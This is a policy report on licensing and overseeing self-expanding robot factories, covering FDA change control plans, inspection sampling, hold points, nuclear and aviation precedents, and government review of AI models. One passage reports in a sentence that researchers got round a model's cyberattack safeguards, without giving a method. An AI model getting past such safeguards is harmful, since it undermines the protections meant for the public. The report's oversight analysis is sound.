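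Before each change, the maker has to check that the plan describes it, that the work followed the plan's methods and that the result met the plan's limits. If all three are true, the maker records the change in its own files and goes ahead. Otherwise it must consult the ordinary rules, which will usually require a new submission, because plans are only for changes significant enough to need one. The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Retraining that made the system 20% faster without loss of accuracy needed no submission because the plan covered it, but using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug did need one. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". Changes to the plan itself generally need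 FDA review too.

The most useful idea for a factory is that the impact assessment must compare each changed version with the device before any of the changes, not just with the previous version. This would expose a stopping distance that grows by 1% a week.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison for Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans to help diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if that information is missing. The plan required version 2 to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 44.6% of the patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled it out in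 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. These gains could be due to chance, but the data ruled out a loss anywhere near 10 points, so version 2 passed.

A factory regulator could copy this method by testing the old and new safety software on the same staged scenarios of people approaching a robot. It should not copy the ten-point margin, which would allow a detector that notices 99.9% of people to get worse until it missed about one in ten. Some tests should also be new each time, because developers who repeatedly see results from the same cases may end up tuning the software to them.

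Few makers have used the plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A separate count, in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) authorised in 2024. The two results are hard to reconcile, but in both, most devices had no plan. Dabek's team could not identify why so few makers used them.

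The public can see only part of what the plans contain. Of the 43, 72% had public documents that covered all four elements: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way to notify users. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with plans and found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or set a level of decline that would trigger retraining. The makers may have given the FDA these details privately. For nine of the 34, the FDA's database disagreed with the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the differences by hand. A factory regulator would need a more reliable register, since neighbours and fire crews would want to know how large a plant may grow.

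Other authorities are taking up the idea. An international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that the maker defined in its first assessment do not need a new one, but the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. That omission would be serious for a factory, because a definition such as "further expansion as required" could cover anything. A proposed reform of EU medical device law would also introduce the plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that they help only with changes that a maker can anticipate, and that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate them.

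The FDA's plans control how a device changes but do not limit how many copies its maker can sell. A plan for a factory would need limits on both size and design, because the factory's hazards change with its size.

### Proposals for continuous compliance

A more ambitious idea is to continuously measure how far a machine has departed from its approved state. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, proposes this for autonomous robots. The approved state is a region, not a single point. If a robot is allowed up to 0.8 metres to stop, a stopping distance of 0.7 metres is inside the region and counts as zero departure, while 0.9 metres is 0.1 metres outside it. A robot that strays beyond a set tolerance would lose some of its permissions or face a new evaluation.

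Eide and Holt concede that no single number can capture a robot's whole state, so an operator would have to watch a set of indirect measurements. They also separate changes in the robot from changes in its surroundings. If the surroundings drift too far from those in which the robot was tested, the approval no longer describes the place where it works. The robot then needs a new certificate, or the authority must revise the conditions of the old one; restricting the robot is the wrong response. A self-expanding factory changes its surroundings with every hall it adds, so under this scheme expansion would keep triggering new reviews.

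False alarms, like dangerous failures, would increase as the fleet grew. To limit false alarms, the draft would disregard a single bad score until a repeat test or other evidence confirmed it. Collisions and excessive force would still trigger a safe stop immediately.

The earlier ARC proposal, also from Wybe Labs, sets out how a robot could earn more independence. For one illustrative type of permission, used in places such as care homes, Eide and Holt suggest requiring at least 400 hours of supervised work at the site with no more than one intervention. Robots that learn from the whole fleet would get less independence unless each site controlled the updates. Because each permission covers a single robot, the example plant's first 1,000 robots would need 400,000 supervised hours. If one person watched one robot at a time, that would be a year's work for 200 people. A factory could use the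 method only if hours from one robot counted towards identical ones, or if one person could supervise many robots.

Both schemes are proposals, not law or established certification. Wybe Labs also devised the tests and permissions they rely on, so it would benefit if regulators adopted them. ARC describes its thresholds as informed suggestions that experience should correct. Regulators could still use continuous measurement to decide when to look more closely, but it should not replace approval, because an operator could stay within the approved region indefinitely by persuading regulators to define it broadly enough.

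### How many robots to examine

If inspectors can examine 200 robots a year, they soon see only a tiny share of the example plant.

| Years after start | Robots | Share covered by 200 examinations | Examinations needed to cover 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 400 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 5% | 800 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 2.5% | 1,600 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 1.25% | 3,200 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 0.6% | 6,400 |

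The share of robots inspected is a poor measure of what a sample can show. If 1% of robots are defective, the chance that a randomly chosen robot is sound is 0.99, and the chance that 299 of them are all sound is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. An inspector who examines 299 randomly chosen robots and finds no defects can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are defective. The calculation does not include the size of the fleet, so 299 is enough for 32,000 robots or for a million. If the inspector examines only 200 and finds no defects, the limit at the same confidence level is 1.5%.

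The test is hard for an operator to pass, even if the plant meets the 1% standard. If one robot in 200 is defective, a sample of 299 will contain no defects only about 22% of the time. The regulator could instead examine 473 robots and allow one defect, which gives the same confidence. It has to choose the rule before it starts, because that confidence no longer holds if an inspector keeps adding robots until the result looks good.

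Sampling works badly for rare faults that can kill. If one robot in 10,000 has a cracked shoulder joint that could drop its arm on someone, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including one, though a fleet of 32,000 would have about three. Even if the defect rate stays at one per cent, the number of defective robots rises from ten to 320 as a fleet grows from 1,000 to 32,000. To show that a fleet of 32,000 had fewer than ten defective robots, inspectors would have to examine about 8,300 and find no defects. For severe faults, the regulator should rely on design analysis, on tests of every unit by equipment that the plant's robots did not build, and on keeping people out of the robots' reach.

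The sample must also be random. Robots near the entrance may be newer, and robots in the repair bay are often missing from a list of working machines. If inspectors leave out a hall because it is hard to make safe, their result does not apply to that hall. They should check the full list against the robots in the factory, draw serial numbers from it at random, and then find those exact robots.

Even a perfect sample goes out of date as the plant builds more robots or changes their software. Suppose inspectors approve the example plant's robots after six months, when there are about 1,414, and the next day a worn tool starts to damage every new robot. By the end of the year, 586 robots would be damaged, or 29% of the fleet. A bad software update could affect the whole fleet overnight. Inspectors should take each sample from the robots built since the last approval, and retest shared software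 whenever it changes. The example plant would need about 299 examinations a year however large the fleet becomes, which is work for one and a half engineers if each examines one robot a day. A plant that doubled every six months would need twice as many examinations.

### A specimen approval with hold points

No regulator has issued an approval for a self-expanding factory. A sample approval for the example plant could permit a range of changes and set hold points, like those in building inspections, which the operator may not pass until the regulator agrees in writing.

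The first approval would cover up to 2,000 robots of one named model at one site, with a named version of the safety software and closure of up to 80% by kind. Within these limits, the operator could replace worn-out robots, update planning software that has no access to the safety controls, and move machines inside a hall as long as exits stay clear and stopping distances stay within the approved figures. The operator would have to log each change and, every month, compare the plant with its originally approved state.

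| Hold point | What has to wait | Evidence that releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling: 2,000 robots, 4,000, 8,000 and so on | The next robot above the limit | 299 new robots, all sound; a stop test of all linked machines; a fire and escape review for the next size; accounts of robots and parts that balance |
| Each new site | The first robot to start work there | A safety case for that site; tests in every hall; a visit by the fire service; staff who can show that they can stop the plant |
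| Each rise in closure | Use of the newly self-made parts | Tests by an outside laboratory; a new estimate of doubling time; proof that cutting off supplies would still stop expansion |
| Each change to safety software | Installation beyond a small trial group | The old and new versions compared on the same tests; a trial in a hall without people; a tested way to restore the old version |

Like the triggers for special oversight, the doubling limit should cover all sites under common control. It should also apply to the value of machinery other than robots, because adding presses and machine tools can double the plant's capacity while the number of robots stays the same.

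To avoid a pause, the operator could apply when it reaches 1,500 robots, about five months before it reaches 2,000. Inspectors would examine 150 of the first 500 new robots at that point and 149 of the next 500 just before the limit. Together, the two samples give at least as much confidence as a single sample of 299, and the second would catch a fault that began after the application.

A rise in closure is the least obvious reason for a hold. If the plant starts making its own gearboxes, its robots may be no more dangerous, but it needs its suppliers less, and the regulator may lose a way to halt its growth. A hold for every new bracket would be excessive. The hold could apply to any safety part, to any part whose supply the regulator relies on being able to cut off, and to every rise of five percentage points in closure by kind. For a robot with 1,000 types of part, the five-point rule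 would mean one hold for every 50 types that the plant stops buying.

Safety software needs an exception to prior approval, because if someone hacks the robots, waiting several weeks for approval could be more dangerous than installing a repair without it. The operator should be free at any time to stop robots, slow them down or keep them farther from people, and to install an urgent repair on robots that work in empty halls, as long as it tells the regulator within a day. People could not return to those halls until the regulator had approved the repair.

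### If the regulator is late

The approval should set a deadline for each decision, such as 60 days after a complete application. If the regulator misses the deadline, the application could either count as approved or stay on hold. Automatic approval protects the operator from a neglectful regulator, but the more overworked the regulator was, the more plants would expand without being checked. In the specimen, therefore, a missed deadline never releases a hold point. The plant may keep working at its approved size and replacing worn-out robots, so a delay holds up its growth but does not close it.

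European law puts similar pressure on the assessor. A maker renewing a design certificate must apply between 12 and six months before it expires, and the notified body must finish its review before the expiry date. The Machinery Regulation does not provide for automatic renewal if the body is late. In a declared emergency, a member state may temporarily allow into use, without the notified body's check, certain machines that the EU has designated as crisis-relevant. The maker must still show in another way that the machines meet the safety requirements, and the permission ends no later than the emergency. A factory regulator could similarly require every test but let a second approved assessor do the tests when its own staff are late.

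### The operators' objection

Operators would object that waiting for the regulator at hold points would limit their growth. If the example plant waited three months at each doubling, it would double every 15 months instead of every 12, and after five years it would have 16,000 robots instead of 32,000. Finished machines would stand idle while the operator paid for them, and a competitor in a country without hold points would grow faster. Delay can also make products worse. Under the EU's present medical device rules, the cost of reassessment often leads makers to freeze their AI when it goes on sale, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

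A hold point is meant to limit growth to the pace of checking. If a plant doubles again before anyone has examined the last doubling, a shared fault reaches twice as many robots, and people come to depend on twice as much machinery that may have to stop. Checking need not be slow, because the number of robots sampled stays the same as the fleet grows, and an operator that applies early and keeps good records may not have to wait at all.

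This reply works only if someone does the checking. A hold point without an inspector causes delay without making anyone safer, and operators have reason to fear this because OSHA is short of inspectors. Operators could pay for the extra staff through fees that rise with each approved expansion, although a regulator that depended on those fees might become reluctant to refuse approval. European law addresses part of this risk for notified bodies by forbidding them to base managers' and assessors' pay on the number of assessments or their results. The reply also doesn't address foreign competition. A government that imposed hold points when other countries did not would have to accept slower growth than its rivals or persuade them to adopt similar rules.

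## Designing a government licence

A hold point works only if an official has the legal power to refuse the next step. No official has that power over the growth of an ordinary factory as a whole, so a government that wanted hold points would have to create a licence or extend one it already issues. Governments have decades of experience, some of it bad, with requiring permission for reactors, dangerous chemicals and aircraft.

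### Permissions for reactors, chemicals and aircraft

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a reactor's construction and operation together in a combined licence. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses with acceptance criteria for each, and the operator may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the reactor meets all the criteria. Vogtle 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to reach that point, according to the NRC's *NRC Authorizes Vogtle Unit 3 Fuel Loading and Operation* (2022). Southern Nuclear applied for the licence in 2008 and received it in 2012 (American Nuclear Society, *A series of firsts delivers new Plant Vogtle units*, 2025). The company completed the last of 398 items on 29 July 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*. Five days later Gregory Bowman, director of the NRC's Vogtle office, signed the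 letter that allowed operation, *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met* (2022). The NRC relied mainly on the company's notices of completion and on its own inspections of the work (NRC, 2022). For applications accepted since October 2026, the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) caps the fee for reviewing a combined licence at $30.1 million, or $15.0 million if the site and design already have approval.

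The lower cap is a useful precedent for a factory that builds copies of an approved plant. The list of criteria is useful too, because both sides know years ahead what the operator must show. But a list covers only the faults someone thought to include. Engineering News-Record's *Long-Delayed Vogtle Nuclear Unit Goes Online* (2023) quotes a state construction monitor who blamed repeated shutdowns during Vogtle 3's start-up on causes such as wiring errors and "designs not installed". So a factory that has passed all its tests should still start slowly, with few robots and nobody in the halls.

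Britain licenses nuclear operators and their sites under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has broad discretion over whether to grant a licence and on what terms, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. The applicant writes to ONR's Chief Nuclear Inspector with evidence about its organisation and the site. The company behind Sizewell C, a planned power station in Suffolk, applied in 2020 and received its licence in May 2024 (Shaw, 2024, *Sizewell C granted nuclear site licence*). The licence has 36 conditions, covering matters from design to decommissioning, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear site licence issued for UK's Sizewell C*. The industry pays most of the cost of regulation. *How we charge for nuclear regulation*, an older ONR booklet, says that ONR recovers about 95% of its running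 costs from the industry and government departments.

Even with a site licence, Sizewell C's operator needs permission from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to start nuclear construction and for each later key stage, up to commercial operation and beyond. According to ONR's *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C* (2024), the two obstacles to the licence in 2022 were the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of land at the site, not the reactor. A factory regulator should also examine who controls the operator. A plant manager cannot keep a promise to stop expansion if the parent company, or an AI supplier under contract, can overrule the decision.

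The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012 and Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) sort sites that hold dangerous chemicals into two tiers by tonnage. Operators in the lower tier must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Those in the upper tier must also submit a safety report and review it at least every five years. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive and an environmental regulator assess the report together and charge for their time. They expect the report three to six months before construction, which may not begin until the operator has their conclusions. The authorities do not issue a licence, but they must prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient.

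The directive's tiers make it the nearest existing model for rules that tighten as a site grows. A site enters the lower tier at 50 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas and the upper tier at 200 tonnes. If the example plant began with 60 tonnes and its stock doubled every year, it would enter the upper tier after about 21 months. The directive requires operators to tell the authorities before a change that moves a site up a tier. But a plant that used electricity instead of gas might never reach either threshold, however many robots it built.

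An aircraft maker in the United States needs a production certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to mass-produce an approved design under its own quality system. An FAA manager signs the certificate after the agency examines the quality manual and audits the plant. The rules set no deadline for the decision, American applicants pay the FAA no fee, and the certificate has no expiry date. The certificate lists the models the company may build and normally sets no limit on the number of aircraft. The holder must get approval before moving a factory and must immediately report any change to its premises that could affect aircraft safety. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

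### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve work on its behalf. In the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. A Boeing employee who found a fault might have to delay their own employer's product.

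Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command, based on a single sensor. An early version could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and the software could act repeatedly. Some FAA officials who had considered the early version did not know about the increase, and the FAA had by then delegated approval of the system's safety assessment to Boeing. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Congressional investigators later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees authorised to act for the FAA reported undue pressure.

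A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, penalises managers who interfere with those employees, and requires manufacturers to disclose systems that can override the pilots or act without them. It also bars the FAA from delegating certain decisions about new design features until the agency has checked the assumptions behind them. In 2019, the FAA had taken back from Boeing the job of signing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it returned part of it only in September 2025.

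The reforms did not prevent a production failure. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. The FAA then capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month, and did not raise the cap to 42 until October 2025. This is the closest precedent for a growth limit on a factory, because the FAA restricted output until it was satisfied with the quality of the work. The FAA had a strong means of enforcement, since an airline cannot fly an aircraft without an airworthiness certificate. A factory that builds robots for its own use needs no such certificate, so its regulator would need an explicit power to limit how many robots it builds.

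The most relevant part of the 737 MAX story is the growing authority given to software. An operator might begin with planning software that only recommends purchases, then let it place small orders, and later let it commission a factory hall. The operator's own approvers could see each step as a minor update. The licence should therefore allow only the regulator to approve changes that give software more power over expansion or safety. Company staff could still approve routine work, such as a repeated test of an unchanged robot.

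### The cost of a late decision

Slow approval can also do measurable damage. The Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire was ready for fuel in October 1986 but did not receive a full-power licence until March 1990, mainly because of a dispute over evacuation plans. Massachusetts, part of which lay within the evacuation zone, refused to join the planning. A reactor of Seabrook's size, running at 65% of capacity, would have generated about 6.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the wait of nearly three and a half years meant losing up to 22 billion kilowatt-hours. The lead owner was already weakened by cost overruns and a state law that kept it from charging customers for an unfinished plant. The idle reactor made its position much worse, and it went bankrupt in January 1988.

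The Seabrook nuclear plant had a construction permit but needed a separate operating licence, so a basic objection could block it after its owners had spent billions of dollars. The combined licence covers both construction and operation, which moves most such disputes to before construction begins. A factory licence should likewise settle questions about location, neighbours and maximum size at the start, and leave for later only questions that need evidence from a working plant.

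Critics sometimes blame licensing for more than the evidence supports. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) treats the fact that only two reactors entered operation in nearly 40 years as a sign that the old process was inefficient. Both reactors were at Vogtle, and most of their delay came after the NRC had issued the licences. Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024) reports that the project's costs rose from an estimated $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Even the highest fee for a combined licence today is about a thousandth of that final cost, so delay is a much bigger risk to an applicant than fees.

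The NRC is trying to decide faster. Its new hearing rules are meant to resolve the most complex disputes in about 11 to 13.5 months, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), but they do not cover hearings held just before a reactor with a combined licence first operates. A presidential order also calls for final decisions within 12 or 18 months, and the NRC has left those deadlines to a later rule. The agency is also losing experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that one of its commissioners, Bradley Crowell, warned that interns and fellows would replace its most senior staff. A regulator with a deadline and too few qualified staff is more likely to miss the deadline or skip checks.

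### Three possible licences

A government could require operators of self-expanding factories to notify it, to get a single licence if they exceed a threshold, or to get a licence in stages. The designs in the table are adapted from existing law, and no source proposes them for such factories. The threshold would be the combination of reinvestment, doubling time and software authority suggested earlier for special oversight.

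| | Notification | Licence above a threshold | Staged licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest model | Lower-tier chemical sites | Upper-tier chemical sites and aircraft production certificates | British nuclear site licences |
| Authority | Workplace safety regulator | Workplace and environmental regulators acting jointly | The same joint authority, with its own software specialists |
| Applicant | The company that controls the site | The company that controls all linked sites | The same company, with a named director who can stop the plant |
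| Evidence | Size, closure, doubling time, growth plan and emergency contacts | Safety case, outside tests and an audit of the quality system | Safety case for the first size, then results from each stage |
| Fee | $13,500 | $2 million | $2 million, then $1 million for each doubling |
| Deadline | Notice 60 days before start-up; the plant may start unless the regulator objects | Decision within 12 months | 12 months for the first stage, 60 days for each later one |
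| Appeal | To a tribunal, within 21 days of an objection | To a tribunal that can reconsider the evidence | To a technical panel within 30 days, then a court; no growth in the meantime |
| Likely failure | Nobody reads the notices | Operators stay just below the threshold, or grow without limit once licensed | A backlog leads the regulator to let company staff approve stages |

The fees use the NRC's rate of $337 an hour and assume 40 hours of work on a notification, 6,000 on a full licence and 3,000 on each later stage. Inspectors would spend about 2,400 of those 3,000 hours examining 299 robots, at one working day each. The fee for a later stage would be about $1 million. If robots cost $30,000 each, this would add a little over 3% to the $30 million cost of the first 1,000 robots added to the example plant. By the third doubling, the fee would be under 1% of the cost of the added robots,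 because the sample stays the same size. Delay could cost about as much as the fee. If the operator borrowed at 10% a year, keeping $30 million of finished robots idle for three months would cost $750,000 in interest alone.

A regulator that charges by the hour has little incentive to hurry, so the fee should have a cap. Under the NRC's new rule, the applicant does not pay for work beyond the cap unless its own failures caused that work. Some commenters warned that NRC staff would become reluctant to take on work that might exceed a cap. The NRC disagreed and expects the caps to make staff find serious problems earlier, but it had not tested that view when it issued the rule. A factory regulator should have a separate public budget for overruns, so that raising a difficult safety question does not create a financial problem for the team that raises it.

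Notification is the cheapest option and the easiest to justify while no such factory exists. It would mainly help the government know where the plants were and how quickly companies planned to expand them. It would do little to restrain a company that reported its plans accurately and then doubled its plant every year. A single licence above a threshold gives officials a chance to refuse, but they would have to decide using evidence from the plant at its smallest. If a company obtained a licence with 1,000 robots and no numerical limit, its factory could double five times, to 32,000 robots, without further approval.

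The staged licence suits the hazard best because more evidence becomes available as the plant grows. It also creates the most work and the strongest temptation to delegate that work. A sensible plan would require notification now and let the regulator require a staged licence from any operator that crosses the threshold. Small workshops would then file only a few pages, and an operator planning rapid growth would know the later requirements before choosing a site.

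### Does this need a new law?

Britain may be able to license self-expanding factories partly through existing laws and regulators. Its 1974 workplace safety Act lets ministers require a licence for an activity, as they have for high-risk work with asbestos. They could make similar regulations for self-expanding factories without a new Act of Parliament. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, two regulators already act as one authority when a site endangers both workers and the environment. These regulators have inspectors, legal powers and offices, while a new agency would start with few staff and no factories on which to gain experience.

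An existing regulator can also adapt to mass production. In 2026 the NRC proposed separate rules for microreactors, which manufacturers might build in large numbers to a standard design. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), a reactor would qualify only if it held no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material and an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation. This approach limits the harm from each unit before speeding up approval of the copies. A comparable rule for factories might cap the battery energy and flammable material in each hall.

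The argument for new law is that no sector regulator is responsible for the risk of rapid growth. Suppose the example plant plans to double again. The workplace inspector finds the robots well guarded, the fire service approves the exits, the environmental agency finds emissions within the permit, and the planning office has no objection to the building. All four decisions may be correct, yet nobody has asked whether the plant can be stopped at its new size, or whether anyone has examined the software that ordered the expansion. Britain's licensing power covers health and safety, so regulators probably could not use it to refuse a licence because one company was gaining too much industrial or military power.

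American law leaves less room for such a licence. Congress has not given OSHA a general power to license factories, and the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic importance. A federal licence that could halt a whole industry's growth would almost certainly raise such a question. In the European Union, a national licence would have to cover the site rather than individual machines.

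A short new law is easier to justify than a new agency, which would not yet have any plants to supervise. The law could name one existing regulator as the lead, make it responsible for overseeing plants' growth, and require the other regulators to send it their findings. Specialist regulators would still handle fire and pollution, and the lead regulator would have a reason to notice when a plant had doubled in size. Military and competition risks should stay with the authorities that already handle them, because safety inspectors have no special ability to judge such risks.

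### Approving AI models without a licensing law

When lawmakers have not created a licence for a technology, officials who want to control it may turn to other laws, as happened recently in the United States. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop a voluntary framework for examining the most capable AI models before release. The order expressly did not create any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

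Access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, but the two sides settled the terms privately. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and launched it widely only after the administration agreed. By early August officials had reportedly completed the framework, but they kept it secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

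The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy body, opposes the administration on many subjects, so its judgment alone would be weak evidence. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the order set up involuntary approval in practice. The administration's best defence is that export controls let officials act the same day, after researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had shown. Because no threat was made public, outsiders cannot judge which side was right.

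In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review such models, but wants published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability. She points out that export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long had public thresholds, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. A factory licence could work the same way. Operators should know exactly what size and speed of growth require approval, but not what an inspector will test.

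If there is no factory licence, officials might use the same shortcut and restrict the AI model that runs a plant. If the example plant had relied on Fable 5 for planning, it would have lost its planner for 19 days with almost no warning. That might stop expansion, but it could also interrupt repairs or leave robots halfway through a job. A licence that names the regulator, the grounds for a stop and how to carry it out safely would give the government more control than an emergency order aimed at another company's software.

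### Would the factories move abroad?

Binder argues that regulation can slow an industrial explosion but will have great difficulty stopping one. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to another, and if the United States holds back while China does not, China will gain a much larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to hold back, every other country would be strongly tempted to allow the factories, and Binder expects that at least one would.

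This argument is convincing against a ban in one country but weaker against a licence that causes modest delays, because moving takes time too. Suppose hold points lengthen the example plant's doubling time from 12 months to 15, and moving abroad would delay its start by a year. The plant that stays has more robots for the first five years. Both then have 16,000, and the plant abroad has more after that. If moving took two years, the plant that stays would lead for ten. An investor with a very long horizon might still leave, and a country with empty factory halls and cheap electricity could shorten the delay. But a government can keep most of its factories if its checks are quick, and it will lose them sooner if each check takes a year.

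Research on pollution rules also suggests that Binder's argument is too simple. Economists have usually found that weak environmental laws have only a small effect on where companies build factories, because energy, suppliers, skilled workers and customers matter more. But self-expanding factories could be more mobile than the ones in those studies, since with robots they would need fewer workers.

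A country can also ban imports from plants it considers unsafe. European machinery law already applies to imported robots, but it covers the robot itself and not how fast its factory grew. From December 2027 the EU will be able to ban products made with forced labour, whatever their quality, which is a precedent for bans based on how a product is made. An import ban would work best against a factory that depends on exports. The example plant keeps 80% of the machinery it makes, and a ban would have no effect on a plant that kept all of it.

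Governments can reach such a plant more directly by controlling the parts it buys. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If these companies' home governments required a foreign operator to show a safety licence before buying these parts, moving abroad would not free it from oversight. But such parts are easy to hide, and smugglers have already moved large quantities of controlled AI chips. These controls work best on a new plant with low closure and no stockpile, so governments would need to agree on them early.

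The export licences that China will require from 29 December 2026 show how such a system might look, although their purpose is military. They apply to legged robots that meet any of several criteria, including a weight of at least 80 kilograms with batteries, a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour or a range of at least 15 kilometres. *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, lists higher speed and range thresholds for robots with both legs and wheels. The controls also cover joints that are designed for these restricted robots and exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram.

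Most finished humanoids appear to be exempt from China's export controls, according to AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*. The rules are stricter about software and technology. They cover four kinds of software and ten kinds of technology designed for legged robots of any type, including operating systems, training systems, the design of robot arms and hands, and the coordination of many robots. A foreign factory may therefore find it easier to buy a Chinese humanoid than to obtain the designs and software for making one. This hardly matters to an ordinary customer, but a self-expanding factory needs those designs and software to make copies of its robots.

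The Chinese licence is a poor substitute for a safety licence, because officials will consider who receives the goods and whether they have a military use. Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials* explains that applicants for China's dual-use licences must supply a contract, a technical description and proof of the end user and end use. A single licence covers one export to one user and lasts no more than a year. A general licence covers repeated exports for up to three years, long enough for the example plant to grow eightfold. China could add a condition on growth, but other countries would have no say in how China applied it. Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026) places the measures alongside earlier Chinese restrictions on rare-earth metals, which are used in the magnets of many robot motors. A government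 that relied on such controls for safety could find its own factories cut off in a trade dispute.

### Special zones with lighter rules

Some governments and companies would prefer to attract new industries with fewer rules in a limited area. Japan approved a special zone in Fukuoka in 2003 where researchers could test walking robots in public places. In October 2025 Britain proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which ministers could suspend or alter particular rules for supervised trials, and suggested robotics in advanced manufacturing as one use. The government promised not to relax protections for safety and workers. American promoters of "freedom cities" want to go further, with new settlements on federal land where companies could avoid some of the usual federal approvals, including those for reactors.

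Every licence design suffers from a lack of evidence from real plants, which a zone could help to provide. A small trial factory far from houses could produce figures on stopping times, copied faults and stock records that no simulation would. Officials could reasonably relax rules that cause delay without protecting anyone, such as those requiring separate applications for identical buildings. They could also put inspectors from every relevant agency in one office at the site.

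A trial zone should not relax the rules on growth. The zone's boundary limits where a factory can build, but the robots it makes can leave, and software or designs can leave unnoticed. A company that had become an important employer or supplier of machines could also use a successful trial to demand the same exemptions elsewhere. The permission for a zone should therefore set a maximum number of robots and require approval before any of them, or their designs, go to another site. It should also specify what will happen to the machinery when the trial ends.

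## Investigating accidents and stopping production

An official who wanted to stop a self-expanding factory today would have to use powers meant for ordinary workplaces and machines. A British inspector could order a stop on the spot, while an American inspector would first need a judge's order. The European Union's powers over unsafe machinery cover the widest range of harm, but they are hard to apply to robots that a factory builds for its own use.

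### Who can order a stop

| | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Labor Department's request | One inspector | A member state's market surveillance authority |
| Proof needed | A danger likely to kill or seriously hurt someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it | The inspector's opinion that there is a risk of serious personal injury | An evaluation that finds the machine dangerous or in breach of the rules |
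| When it takes effect | When the judge issues the order | Immediately, if the notice says so | After a "reasonable period" for correction |
| Does it cover danger to the public? | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, and sometimes danger to property and the environment |

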